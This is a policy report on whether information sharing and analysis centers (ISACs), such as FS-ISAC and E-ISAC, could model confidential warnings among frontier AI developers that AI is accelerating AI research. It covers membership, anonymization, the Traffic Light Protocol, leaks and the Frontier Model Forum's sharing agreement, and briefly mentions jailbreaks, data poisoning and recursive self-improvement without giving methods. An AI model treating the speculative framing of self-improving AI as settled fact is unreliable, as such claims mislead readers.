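# Information Sharing and Analysis Centers as a Model for Confidential Warnings of AI Research Speedup

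## What ISACs are and what a warning about AI research speedup would be

An information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, lets firms in one industry, many of them competitors, pool reports of threats, mostly cyberattacks, and receive analysis based on everyone's reports. The U.S. finance and electricity industries have each had a center since 1999. A bank that spots a new kind of attack can alert other banks through its center before the public hears of it. This report examines whether frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, could use a similar body to warn one another in confidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research.

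The underlying worry is recursive self-improvement, which Fortune (2026) describes as AI systems taking over meaningful parts of the work of designing and training their successors, so that each generation might build the next faster than people could. If this starts inside one company, its staff will probably see it before anyone else. They could tell rival developers, the government, or people outside both groups. ISACs are a tested way of telling rivals, and some also tell the government.

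### Where the centers came from

The idea of ISACs dates from May 1998, when President Bill Clinton signed the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998). The directive covered critical infrastructure, the physical and computer systems that the economy and government cannot function without, including power, banking, telecommunications, transport, water and emergency services. Computers had linked systems that used to be separate, and a company under attack would often know of it before any official did. Clinton therefore told his officials to encourage owners and operators to set up a "private sector information sharing and analysis center". The directive referred to a single center, but in practice each industry built its own.

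Such a center would gather reports from companies, analyze them, remove sensitive details and pass the results to industry and to a new warning center at the FBI. It would also pass information from the FBI back to companies. The private sector was to decide the design, with federal help in starting up. Clinton suggested modeling the center on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and wanted it to have technical expertise but no part in regulation or law enforcement. The reason is that a company that reports a break-in to its regulator hands over evidence of its own weakness. He also ordered studies of the liability companies might incur by taking part, existing legal barriers to sharing, and ways to protect trade secrets. AI developers would face all three issues.

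The first two ISACs served finance and electricity. The telecommunications industry followed in early 2000, when an existing coordinating center took on the role, according to a history by NSTAC, the presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security. Nineteen information technology companies announced the fourth ISAC in January 2001, as Nextgov's *IT firms unite to share security info* (2001) reported.

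In 2015 President Barack Obama issued an executive order encouraging a broader category of groups, called information sharing and analysis organizations, or ISAOs. An ISAC serves an industry, usually one the government counts as critical infrastructure, while an ISAO can form around a region, a single kind of threat or any other common interest. The difference matters a little for AI, because a handful of developers worried about one problem would qualify as an ISAO without first counting as an infrastructure sector.

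### Finance, electricity and local government

FS-ISAC, the center for financial services, is a non-profit that its members direct and fund. FS-ISAC's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports more than 5,000 member firms in 75 countries, which FS-ISAC says represent $100 trillion in assets. Banks, insurers, exchanges, payment companies and some of their suppliers can join. According to FS-ISAC's *A Global Community Protecting the Global Economy* (2023), annual dues depend on a firm's exposure to cyber risk, which the center judges by the firm's assets, revenue and number of customers for whom it clears trades. Members also accept operating rules and strict sharing protocols.

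Members often get quite specific information. In 2025, two reports about North Koreans posing as IT workers helped a member identify an impostor who had applied for 12 developer and engineering jobs at the firm. Committees of members' own intelligence experts also set a general cyber threat level for each region, which the center publishes. The level stayed at "Guarded" throughout 2025, apart from a brief rise to "Elevated" in the Americas and in Europe, the Middle East and Africa because of attacks by a group called Scattered Spider and the risk of spillover from hostilities in the Middle East. This may be the ISAC product most similar to a warning about AI research speedup, because employees of competing firms agree on one level for a danger they all face. But they are rating outsiders, and can do so without admitting anything about their own firms.

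Other industry centers have similar fee structures. Health-ISAC, for example, charges $2,400 a year to organizations with revenue under $100 million and $30,000 to those with revenue between $10 billion and $15 billion, for the same benefits.

The electricity center, E-ISAC, is instead a division of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit that writes and enforces reliability standards for the power grid. E-ISAC's chief executive, Michael Ball, told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Michael Ball* (2025) that the center serves over 1,900 member and partner organizations, and that its members account for more than 85% of the electricity meters in North America. The industry's regulator therefore runs the center, which is hard to reconcile with Clinton's suggestion. To address this, NERC keeps E-ISAC organizationally separate from its enforcement staff. Companies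 share information voluntarily and may do so anonymously. The center labels what it passes on with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of markings for how widely information may be shared.

The separation is not complete, though. General trends that E-ISAC observes can shape later mandatory standards, and NERC can issue alerts that require companies to report their progress on a fix. E-ISAC also has close ties to government. Through a program called CRISP, it and the Department of Energy exchange classified and unclassified threat information with utilities that serve more than 90% of US customers. Ball asked Congress to fund extending such programs to smaller utilities.

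CRISP began reporting on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking operation, to its participants and the department in October 2022. Microsoft and the US cybersecurity agency CISA told the public in May 2023, so utilities in the program had a seven-month head start in looking for the intruders. A confidential warning about AI research speedup would aim to give its recipients a similar head start, although it is much less obvious what they would do with the time.

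The members of MS-ISAC, the Multi-State center, are government bodies such as states, cities, counties, school districts and police departments. It has existed since the early 2000s and began receiving federal money in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, runs it. Membership was free for about twenty years, until the federal government ended its support on September 30, 2025, and the center began charging fees. StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model After Federal Funding* (2026) reports that eleven states had committed by February 2026 to pay for statewide membership.

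MS-ISAC had 18,574 members on the day its federal funding ended and 5,618 by mid-June 2026, a fall of about 70%, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). Washington State left because of a budget deficit. Kentucky left because it judged, after reviewing its programs, that membership did not give a good return. Kizzee (2026), writing for the operator in *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community*, presents passing 5,000 paying members as a mark of growth. Both accounts are true, but they use different starting points. The comparison with 2025 shows that many members valued the service at less than its price or could not afford it, which free membership had hidden.

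The center's flow of information held up better than its membership. Cybersecurity Dive reported only slight dips in its automated sources, which still include about 400,000 protected devices and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors. The operator's president said the quality of its threat information had not fallen, though he has an interest in saying so. Still, a center could plausibly lose thousands of small members and keep most of its information, provided that the big contributors stay.

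Frontier developers could easily afford dues at any of these rates, so money is unlikely to decide whether they form a center. There are also very few of them. If one of five members stops contributing, the center may lose its most important source of information.

### Speedup and the warning

AI research speedup is the factor by which using AI accelerates AI research. At a speedup of 3, a company makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in three without AI. The speedup is hard to measure because nobody observes the company's pace without AI.

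Speedup is also different from the share of the work that AI does. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* treats a model writing the overwhelming majority of its successor's code as evidence that the loop of self-improvement has partly closed. That may be right, but the share of code AI writes does not show how much faster research is going. If AI writes nine-tenths of the code but researchers wait just as long for experiments to run, progress may be only modestly faster.

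An acceleration warning is a notice from a developer that its speedup has reached, or is nearing, a stated level. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, proposes something similar for use inside companies. It sets out a capability threshold for AI that accelerates AI progress, along with early signs that a lab is getting close to it. It argues that labs should start measuring for those signs now, and should pause development if they see them and have not put protective measures in place. An acceleration warning would report the same finding outside the company.

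The comparison with banking is weaker for warnings about AI research speedup. ISAC members typically share threat indicators, which are technical signs of an attack such as a malicious address or file signature. When a bank reports a criminal's address, every other bank can block it the same day. A developer that reports a speedup would be telling competitors that its own methods are working, and the report would give them nothing similar to block.

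If a developer's staff thought the pace of AI research was dangerous, they might want to warn others because slowing down alone would achieve little while competitors carried on. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies made roughly that case in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). A warning tells others that such tools are now needed. The developer might prefer to give it confidentially because publishing it could cause other problems. Investors might react sharply, given that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) links roughly 40% of the stock market to the AI narrative. Plaintiffs might use a disclosed risk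 in court. News of a breakthrough could also push others to race. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) addresses this last concern for test results on dangerous capabilities, and proposes a neutral agent that collects private information from developers, anonymizes it and keeps it confidential.

Anonymity would offer little protection in a group this small, since members could often guess which of them was furthest ahead. The case for secrecy is also limited because some of this information becomes public anyway. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published research on recursive self-improvement in June 2026, according to Fortune. A confidential channel could add the details a company would hold back, such as a precise level of speedup, a forecast or a sudden jump.

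### Whether anyone has proposed it

There is no known proposal to use an ISAC for exactly this purpose. The closest match, and one of the oldest, is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which used ISACs and ISAOs as a rough analogy for sharing information about certain AI capabilities only with trusted parties. Developers would disclose a particularly powerful or hazardous capability to a limited group, then publish it if analysis found no harm in spreading it further. A system that speeds up AI research could count as such a capability. But the paper focused on misuse by attackers and did not specify what kinds of information the group would share.

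Later proposals covered only security or dangerous capabilities in general. In 2024 a bipartisan group of US senators suggested that Congress explore an AI-focused ISAC as an interface between AI companies and the federal government, to help monitor AI risks. The proposal doesn't mention research speedup, though its wording is broad enough to include it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which has its own plan for early reports of capabilities with both civilian and harmful uses, suggests that the senators' idea might be too broad, because one team handling reports on every kind of AI risk could face an enormous volume of them and would respond more slowly. A warning about research speedup would face the same delay if it were buried among routine security notices.

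The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC to share AI security threats. *AI Integrity* (2026) suggests that members could include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the large data center operators, and agencies including the National Security Agency and the FBI. The paper covers attacks on AI systems, such as data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupt examples in a model's training data. It recommends that the government create an explicit safe harbor, a rule that sharing information about these attacks is not unlawful, because existing antitrust protections may not cover it. Lawmakers wrote those protections for cyber threats, and a report on a company's own research pace is even less like a cyber threat than an attack on an AI system is.

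Writers on research speedup tend to favor openness. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends first that frontier companies and relevant industry bodies publicly share information on trends and risks in the automation of AI research. An ISAC for acceleration warnings would therefore extend proposals about AI security threats to a subject on which the closest policy advice favors publication. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still treated even the security version as something to be established, with its membership rules, funding and decision-making yet to be worked out. Developers already had their own information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, but the government takes no part in it.

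## How ISACs pool reports and keep them confidential

An ISAC asks companies to describe their own security failures to an organization whose members include their competitors. Companies agree largely because the center controls what happens to their reports. Staff remove the company's name, compare the report with others, and send the result to members under rules about who else may see it.

### Joining and reporting

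FS-ISAC, the finance center, vets an organization before giving its staff access. Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, which took effect in 2022, only regulated financial firms and financial trade associations can be full members. Security vendors can join on separate terms, but they can't use SHARE, the platform that carries the center's alerts. Small US banks and credit unions can choose to receive only the intelligence that the center considers critical to the industry. Regulators can't use the center's channels, except for individual staff who need the information for a purpose such as protecting the regulator's own computers. FS-ISAC runs a separate forum, CERES, for central banks and regulators.

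Reporting is voluntary, and members can post directly to SHARE, write to the center's analysts or use a members' email list. A report should concern something that happened to the member, to another financial institution, or to a supplier or infrastructure that the industry depends on. A news article doesn't count as a submission unless the member can link it to events at its own firm. Suitable subjects include intrusions, attempted account takeovers, unpublished software flaws and lessons from past incidents.

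E-ISAC, the electricity center, accepts reports through email, its members' portal, automated feeds, and a phone line staffed around the clock. It asks utilities to report early, even with only preliminary details, because they can update the report later (*Information Sharing Guide*, 2026).

Centers also limit what members may share. The *Info Sharing Guidelines* (2024) of CI-ISAC, an Australian center, prohibit sharing personal information, credit card numbers, leaked company data and confidential company information. FS-ISAC prohibits members from discussing competitively sensitive information about any firm, including its prices, sales and plans.

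These bans do little harm when the subject is a cyberattack, because the useful part of the report is about the attacker. They would be a serious obstacle to a warning about AI research speedup, which is a fact about the developer's own productivity. It is hard to see how a developer could report it without revealing confidential company information or something close to its plans, so a center for these warnings could not simply copy the existing rules.

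### Taking off the sender's name

FS-ISAC publishes alerts without naming the company that supplied the information, unless that company explicitly agrees to be named. The center's staff still know which company it was, because the center's systems check where each submission came from.

E-ISAC lets members post to its portal with or without their names, and its staff remove identifying details before they pass a report on more widely. Vasquez (2021) reported in *Grid's 'town crier' separates cyber signal from noise* that utilities can also choose which groups within the center see their data. Australia's CI-ISAC is stricter, at least in its written rules. Its *Operating Rules* (2026) require it to anonymize a submission before the analysts in its National Intelligence Office process it.

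Small details can also reveal names. REN-ISAC (2023), the center for research and education networks, requires members to remove its name, the names of its mailing lists and the names of other members from anything they pass on. It tells them to paraphrase its emails instead of forwarding them, because an email's header can reveal where it came from.

FS-ISAC's *CERES Operating Rules* list anonymity as a cornerstone of the forum for central banks and regulators, and describe it as "faith" that submissions will pose no competitive threat. The word fits because a sender cannot check what other members have worked out from its report.

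### From report to alert

When a report arrives through SHARE, FS-ISAC's software extracts the threat indicators and compares them with commercial databases and earlier reports. Analysts in the center's Global Intelligence Office then assess the submission. They manually process reports that arrive by other routes before issuing an alert, and write longer studies of particular attackers or trends.

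The center sends alerts to preset groups defined by membership tier, region or shared interest. Members can also take an automated feed that sends new indicators directly to their security systems. Vasquez reported that American Electric Power, a large utility, uses E-ISAC's automated feed to add indicators to its scanning and blocking systems. During a major incident, FS-ISAC may contact members directly or hold a crisis call.

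Follow-up happens mostly in regional calls, which FS-ISAC holds twice a month. Members hear from the center's analysts and discuss the threat level for their region. The center averages the three regional levels to get a global one. FS-ISAC considers an applicant's record of sharing when it chooses members for the committees that set the levels, which gives companies a small incentive to contribute.

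The center is useful largely because it can compare reports. One bank's report of a suspicious address might be a mistake, but five reports of the same address probably mean that someone is attacking the industry. A center with five AI developers as members would have much less to compare.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

The sender also decides how widely recipients may share a report, by labeling it under the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). Cyberattack responders had used the protocol for nearly two decades by 2022, according to CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022). The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, maintains the standard. It published version 1.0 in 2016 and version 2.0 in August 2022, renaming the WHITE label CLEAR and adding a stricter form of AMBER in the newer version. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines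 the labels as follows.

| Label | Who may have the information | When a sender might use it |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual people who received it. In a meeting, that means those present. | Nobody else could act on it without significant risk to the privacy, reputation or operations of the organizations involved. |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organization who need to know. | The conditions for AMBER apply, but the sender wants to keep the information inside the organization. |
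| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organization, and its clients, who need to know in order to protect themselves and prevent further harm. | Recipients need support to act on it, but spreading it beyond the organizations involved carries risk. |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels. | It would help the community's general awareness. |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone, subject to copyright. | It carries little or no foreseeable risk of misuse. |

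"Clients" here means only people or organizations that receive cybersecurity services from the recipient, so a bank's ordinary account holders would not normally qualify. "Community" is much broader. If the sender doesn't define it, recipients should assume it means everyone who works in cyber defense. A developer that marked an acceleration warning GREEN without defining "community" would therefore be allowing recipients to share it with anyone in the field.

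Inside an ISAC, the effect of a label also depends on who holds the report. According to CISA, the center's management can pass a member's AMBER report to all the members. A member that receives it can't pass it to another member, but members that received it can discuss it with each other. If the sender chose AMBER+STRICT, even the center's management must ask permission before passing it to members.

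FIRST's definitions leave it unclear who in an ISAC may see a report marked AMBER+STRICT. FIRST says that an "organization" can be as broad as all the members of an information sharing organization, which seems to let every member see the report. CISA repeats that definition but treats each member as a separate organization. A sender who cares about the difference should name the permitted recipients in the report, because FIRST requires recipients to follow any extra restrictions the sender sets.

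CISA advises staff at government cybersecurity agencies that they can share AMBER information with national security partner agencies and regional governments that need to know it. An AMBER warning that a developer sent to one agency could therefore reach others. AMBER+STRICT would keep it within the first agency unless the developer agreed to wider sharing.

Unlabeled information could also cause confusion, because FS-ISAC treats it as AMBER, while CISA tells people in spoken discussions to assume it is CLEAR, which means they could repeat it to anyone. Developers and officials who planned to talk by phone would need to agree on a default beforehand. FS-ISAC's 2022 rules also keep the old WHITE label and define AMBER slightly differently from FIRST. Their definition allows sharing with contractors who have a duty of confidentiality, but it does not mention clients. FIRST makes the sender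 responsible for ensuring that recipients understand the labels.

TLP is a convention that CISA describes as "not legally binding", and FIRST states that it is not a formal classification scheme. It doesn't change freedom of information laws or the 2015 sharing act, which protects some of the threat indicators that companies send to federal agencies. The US government follows the labels on information that companies share voluntarily, but only when they don't conflict with law or policy, according to the White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024). It does so because companies will not cooperate with agencies they can't trust with their data.

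The standard contains no penalty for sharing a report more widely than its label allows. Recipients who want to do so must ask the sender. If they share it without asking, the consequences depend on any other agreements they have signed, such as an employment contract or a company's membership agreement. A journalist who obtains the report has usually signed no such agreement.

TLP restricts who can see information, but it also does little to restrict how they use it. CISA tells recipients of an AMBER+STRICT report that they can use it to protect outside organizations, as long as they don't share the report itself. This makes sense for cyberattacks, where senders want the information used as widely as possible. But the sender of an acceleration warning would worry at least as much about how a rival used it as about who read it.

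### What members agree to

FS-ISAC makes TLP binding on its members by contract. Members sign an agreement that includes the operating rules, and FS-ISAC's *End User License Agreement* makes following the labels a condition of using the platform. Members may use confidential information as needed to reduce risk in their own organizations. They may share it only with people who need to know it and have a duty to keep it confidential. They must return it on request, where the law allows, and report any loss to FS-ISAC immediately.

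These terms would probably not stop an AI developer from exploiting a rival's warning. The license lets members use the center's content only for their "internal operational purposes". A developer that learned a competitor had reached a speedup of 3 could move half its researchers onto automating research to catch up, and argue that this was an internal operational purpose. It would not have shown the warning to anyone outside. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement among AI developers instead lists the uses it permits.

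FS-ISAC also exempts information that a member can show it already had or developed independently. This exemption would be hard to police among AI developers, who often work on similar ideas at the same time.

A CI-ISAC rule comes closer to what developers would need. A member that has to destroy information must also notify the affected member discreetly, "without seeking any unfair advantage" over anyone. A center for acceleration warnings would want a similar duty covering everything that members receive, though proving that a company had sought an advantage would be difficult.

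Confidentiality also has legal limits. FS-ISAC's rules do not permit a member to refuse an order from a court or government authority to hand over confidential information. If the law allows, the member must make reasonable efforts to tell the center in advance, so that the companies affected can ask for a protective order.

A member that breaks the license can lose its access immediately and forfeit the fees it has paid. FS-ISAC's board reviews breaches of the antitrust rules and can end a company's membership. Former members must still follow the labels on AMBER and RED information. Disputes go to binding arbitration in New York, Paris or Singapore, depending on where the company is based, and the parties generally can't disclose even that a case exists. The lost fees would be trivial for a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and losing access would hurt it only if the other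 members were sending it valuable information.

FS-ISAC receives reports from CISA, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and Europol under formal arrangements, and from several others under informal ones. It passes these reports to its members, but it shares a member's information with its government partners only with that member's explicit permission, and without naming the member.

### Keeping E-ISAC apart from enforcement

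The electricity center's parent organization, NERC, can punish the center's members, a problem FS-ISAC does not have. Utilities that fail to meet NERC's mandatory cybersecurity standards can face fines of millions of dollars, and a report of an intrusion may reveal such a failure.

NERC separates the E-ISAC from its compliance staff in several ways. Its code of conduct prohibits E-ISAC staff from sharing information about possible violations and bars compliance staff from seeking it from the center, a spokesperson told Utility Dive. The two groups use separate computer networks. E&E News' *Grid monitor gambles on more utility information-sharing* describes badge-locked doors between them, and Tom Alrich, a security consultant, told Utility Dive that NERC had built "a literal wall" through its Washington office.

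Many utilities accept this, but their in-house lawyers occasionally advise them not to share certain information with E-ISAC because of possible liability, which could include enforcement, according to a CSC 2.0 report covered by Utility Dive. CSC 2.0 is the continuation of a cybersecurity commission that Congress created in 2019. NERC answered that its process had worked "effectively and without fail".

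That may be true. None of the critics quoted by Utility Dive or Vasquez pointed to a case in which information had reached the enforcement side. The lawyers' advice still makes sense for a utility, because staying quiet usually does it little harm and a fine could be large. Only a tenth of members shared anything through the center's portal in 2019. Fear of fines may be one reason, but E-ISAC's chief executive at the time, Manny Cancel, said that a lack of staff time at utilities was another possible one.

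Patrick Miller, a former NERC auditor, has long argued for moving E-ISAC out of NERC entirely. CSC 2.0 concluded that the center would probably lose key funding and relationships if it moved, and called this an obstacle "without an obvious solution". Ron Fabela, a technology executive at a cybersecurity company, suggested that CISA could run the center, but warned that federal agencies tend to lag behind private industry in this area.

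E-ISAC's 2026 guide includes the question of whether sharing information will trigger regulatory action. E-ISAC answers that it is separate from enforcement and conducts no compliance reviews, but it doesn't explicitly say no. It also reminds utilities that a voluntary report doesn't replace any report they are legally required to make. A utility might therefore report the same intrusion twice, once to E-ISAC in confidence and once to an authority that can act against it.

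E-ISAC's experience suggests that an AI center inside an agency with power over developers would make their lawyers nervous even if the agency kept its promises. It would be easier to keep enforcement out of the center from the start than to separate the two later and persuade everyone that the separation works.

### CRISP and automatic sharing

Most reports to an ISAC are sent because somebody at a company decides to send them. The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) largely removes that decision. Participating utilities install sensors at the outer edge of their networks. The sensors collect threat data and send it, encrypted, to two national laboratories, Pacific Northwest and Argonne, according to E&E News' *DOE seeks to offer cyberthreat-sharing defenses to small utilities*. Experts there analyze the data and send alerts and defensive tools back to utilities, while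 protecting the identities of the companies that supplied it.

The laboratories can also compare the data with classified intelligence. The Department of Energy, which developed the program with utilities, says the analysis uses classified and unclassified tools to find patterns across the industry. A company could not find these patterns alone. The department handed management of the program to the private sector in 2014, and E-ISAC now runs it. Participants pay a fee, keep ownership of their data, and can speak directly with the analysts. The program is also open to oil and gas companies.

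Because CRISP's participants serve most US electricity customers, its data can also show the government when an attack has not spread. In December 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds software, which many large utilities used. Vasquez reported that E-ISAC sent the government anonymized reports on how the attack might have affected the industry and used CRISP data to show agencies there was little malicious activity in the electricity sector.

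Some utilities were wary of CRISP. Miller said they hadn't always trusted where the information would go or who would see it. Price was also a barrier. CRISP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars around the time of the SolarWinds attack, though the price had come down by August 2021.

A program like CRISP would prevent a company from quietly deciding not to report an AI research speedup. But CRISP's sensors work at the edge of a network because attackers have to cross it. Evidence of a speedup would be in a developer's internal experiments and staff records, so equivalent sensors would have to be placed among its most valuable secrets.

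### One report from start to finish

Suppose an intruder gets into a mid-sized US bank that belongs to FS-ISAC. The steps in this example follow the center's rules, but the times are invented because the rules set no deadlines.

On Monday morning a bank's security team finds malicious software on a server and traces it to a fake invoice that an employee opened. The team identifies the address the software was contacting and the file's signature, which so far only the bank knows.

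At 11 a.m. an analyst at the bank posts these details, which include no customer data, to SHARE and marks them TLP:AMBER. The center's systems confirm which bank sent the report, extract the address and signature, and look for matches in earlier reports. The center's analysts can now find out who the victim is and what happened.

That afternoon the center sends an alert. Other members learn what the fake invoice looked like, which address to block and which file to search for, but not which bank the intruder entered. Members with an automated feed may be blocking the address before anyone has read the alert. Small institutions that chose the lighter option don't receive the alert yet, unless the center rates the threat as critical.

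A second bank searches its records on Monday evening and finds traffic to the same address. It probably has an intruder too, so it sends in its own report. The center's analysts know that both banks are victims, but neither bank learns the other's name unless the other agrees to let the center share it. The second bank can share the alert with staff who need to know and with a security contractor bound by confidentiality, but not with its customers or the press.

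So far the center has told the government nothing. On Tuesday the analysts ask the first bank whether they can inform CISA, and the bank agrees. They tell CISA about the attack but do not name the victim. If the bank had refused, CISA would have had to find out some other way. The bank deals with its own regulators separately, under whatever reporting rules apply to it.

By Wednesday several more banks have reported the same attack. The center opens a chat channel to all members on an AMBER basis, its usual practice in an incident according to FS-ISAC's *Incident Response*. Members use it to compare technical details and defenses. Victims sometimes let only those directly affected see the technical details, so some members might still learn less than others.

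At the end of the week, the regional committee might vote to raise the threat level. In May 2024, the committee for the Americas raised its level to Elevated because of attacks by Scattered Spider. FS-ISAC's *Risk Summary Report* (2024), a weekly bulletin for community institutions, gave this reason and mentioned that the targets included FS-ISAC members.

A warning of AI research speedup would benefit much less from the same steps, because analysts would have no database of past speedups to compare it with. Removing the developer's name would also make the warning less useful, because recipients would want to know who made the claim before deciding whether to believe it.

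### Leaks

The procedure depends on everyone who receives a report following the label, and sometimes people don't. On a Monday in July 2026, WaterISAC, the center for water utilities, sent its members a TLP:AMBER report on cyberattacks against utilities in Minnesota. That Thursday, WIRED published an article about the report, under a headline about a leaked memo that tied the attacks to Iran. That evening, WaterISAC told members in its *Important Note Regarding Leaked Information* (2026) that it had not leaked the report.

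If that is right, the report probably came from a member or from someone a member had shared it with. An AMBER label allows members to pass a report to colleagues and clients who need it, so many people may have had access within three days. A source like that is hard to trace, and members have little reason to fear expulsion if the center can't identify who broke the rules.

Andy Jabbour, writing for the security firm Gate 15, described another case, in which a reporter published a restricted advisory. He said it contained nothing highly sensitive, but he called publishing it irresponsible because doing so damages the trust that information sharing depends on. He has a point about the damage, but reporters have not agreed to follow TLP, and some will reasonably decide that the public should know about an attack on its water supply. They would have an even stronger reason to publish a warning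 that AI had begun to speed up AI research.

A leak of a warning sent to four rival developers would be easier to trace than a leak of a report sent to a whole industry, provided that each company limited the warning to a few named people. But it would do more harm, because the warning would describe the sender rather than an attacker. It is hard to judge how often ISAC reports leak, because the known cases are the ones that reached the press. A member that passed a report to another company would probably leave no public trace, and FS-ISAC's arbitration rules would keep most disputes about it private.

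## The case for a confidential channel among AI developers

The simplest ISAC for research speedup would have only the leading AI developers as members. A company that saw its research accelerating would tell its rivals and no one else. Nobody seems to have published a full defense of this arrangement, but most of the argument for it appears in what the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the developers' own non-profit, has written about sharing information on AI risks in general.

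### The argument

The argument starts with the fact that a company's own staff can notice a speedup before outsiders do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), claimed that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He had evidence for this that outsiders could not see.

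Outsiders can be slow to notice AI progress even when the evidence is public. Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that the newest models' hacking abilities had followed a nearly two-year trend that few policymakers knew about (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He also cited an early 2025 forecast that scores on a software engineering test would rise from roughly 60% to 87% within a year. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026.

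This example only partly supports a private channel. If officials missed a trend that anyone could have seen in published test scores, secrecy was not the reason, and Meserole concluded that industry should do more to inform the public and policymakers. But no public test measures research speedup, so outsiders would have much less evidence of it.

Rivals are also well placed to interpret a warning. Researchers at another developer run similar experiments with similar tools, so they can judge whether a claimed threefold speedup is plausible and whether their own company is close to it. An official would need someone to explain the claim, and many of the people able to do so work for the sender's competitors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) similarly says that sharing among the Forum's members works when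 it connects the teams that build the technical fixes. It adds that experts from other fields, particularly cybersecurity, can offer insights that individual companies lack.

The last part of the argument is that confidentiality encourages candor. According to the forum, the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear a regulatory penalty, a competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Keeping a warning from the public and the government eases the fears about regulators and lawsuits. A company might tell five rivals that its research had tripled in speed, even if it would never put that in writing for shareholders or plaintiffs.

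However, keeping a warning secret from the public does not protect the developer that sends it from competitive disadvantage, because its competitors receive the warning. To address this, the channel needs limits on how recipients use the information, which the FMF's agreement has and ordinary ISAC rules mostly lack.

### The agreement of March 2025

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) began in July 2023 with a mandate to set up secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share such information with one another. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that members' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year working with the forum on the agreement's scope and legal protections. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI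 is not a member.

Before the agreement, Anthropic had published several ways to jailbreak a model (get around its safeguards), and OpenAI had published reports on people misusing its products. The forum helped notify researchers in similar roles at the other companies. This information was not very sensitive because it was already public or about to be. The agreement allows members to share things they don't intend to publish.

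It covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws in frontier models. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to frontier models or to manipulate them. A member might share details of an attacker, a method of attack or a threat indicator.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. The forum's examples are abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, and model autonomy.

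The forum does not mention research speedup in any of the three. "Model autonomy" comes closest. A developer that found its model could finish a long research project without supervision could probably report it under that heading. It would be harder to report there that the whole company was now doing research three times as fast, because speedup also depends on the company's staff, computing power and use of its models. Two companies with equally capable models could have quite different speedups, so a report about the model alone would leave out the figure that an acceleration warning is meant to convey.

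The announcement's opening sentence used a broader phrase, "capability advances", which might have covered a speedup. *FMF Information Sharing*, the standing description on the Frontier Model Forum's website, refers only to "capabilities of concern". The announcement may just have been worded more loosely. Either way, the examples the forum stresses most are weapons and cyberattacks.

### The permitted uses

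Members may use what they receive only in the nine ways on the forum's list, shown in the table. The table's last column is an interpretation and not part of the agreement.

| Permitted use | What it covers | What a rival might do with a warning about speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Detecting threats better and building up intelligence on attackers | Little, because a speedup is not an attack |
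| Safe development of models | Safety-specific development practices, such as generating training data to close a known safety gap | Add safety checks to the models that do its research |
| Incident response | Preparing procedures and countermeasures for safety and security incidents | Plan for a sudden speedup of its own |
| Model evaluations | Benchmarks and red-teaming (simulated attacks) that look for safety and security risks | Test its own models for the same research abilities |
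| Safeguards | Defenses against known methods of attack | Little |
| Safety research | Research that promotes responsible development and makes independent evaluations possible | Start some safety research earlier |
| Safety guidance development | Internal policies, governance frameworks and compliance procedures on safety and security | Add a speedup threshold to its safety policy |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Spotting anomalous behavior, unauthorized access or misuse | Watch its own research agents more closely |
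| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and fixing security gaps in its own systems | Check that its research systems are secure |

Most of these would be reasonable responses to a warning. Several of the forum's descriptions include the phrase "for safety and security purposes only", or something similar, so a member that used a rival's warning to speed up its own research would break the agreement. This restriction is an improvement on FS-ISAC's license.

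None of the nine mentions the pace of development. This matters because the obvious reason to warn a rival is that the rival might slow down too. A company that delayed a training run because of a warning could probably describe the delay as safety-specific development or as following its internal policy. But a cautious lawyer might want the agreement to mention such delays explicitly, especially since companies that slow down together after a private exchange could appear to be colluding.

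Enforcement is a bigger problem. If a recipient later moved staff onto automating research, it would be nearly impossible to show that a rival's warning was the reason. The forum's public descriptions of the agreement don't mention penalties, audits or complaint procedures. The forum does say that its "legal and technical architecture" protects intellectual property, and that architecture might include such terms.

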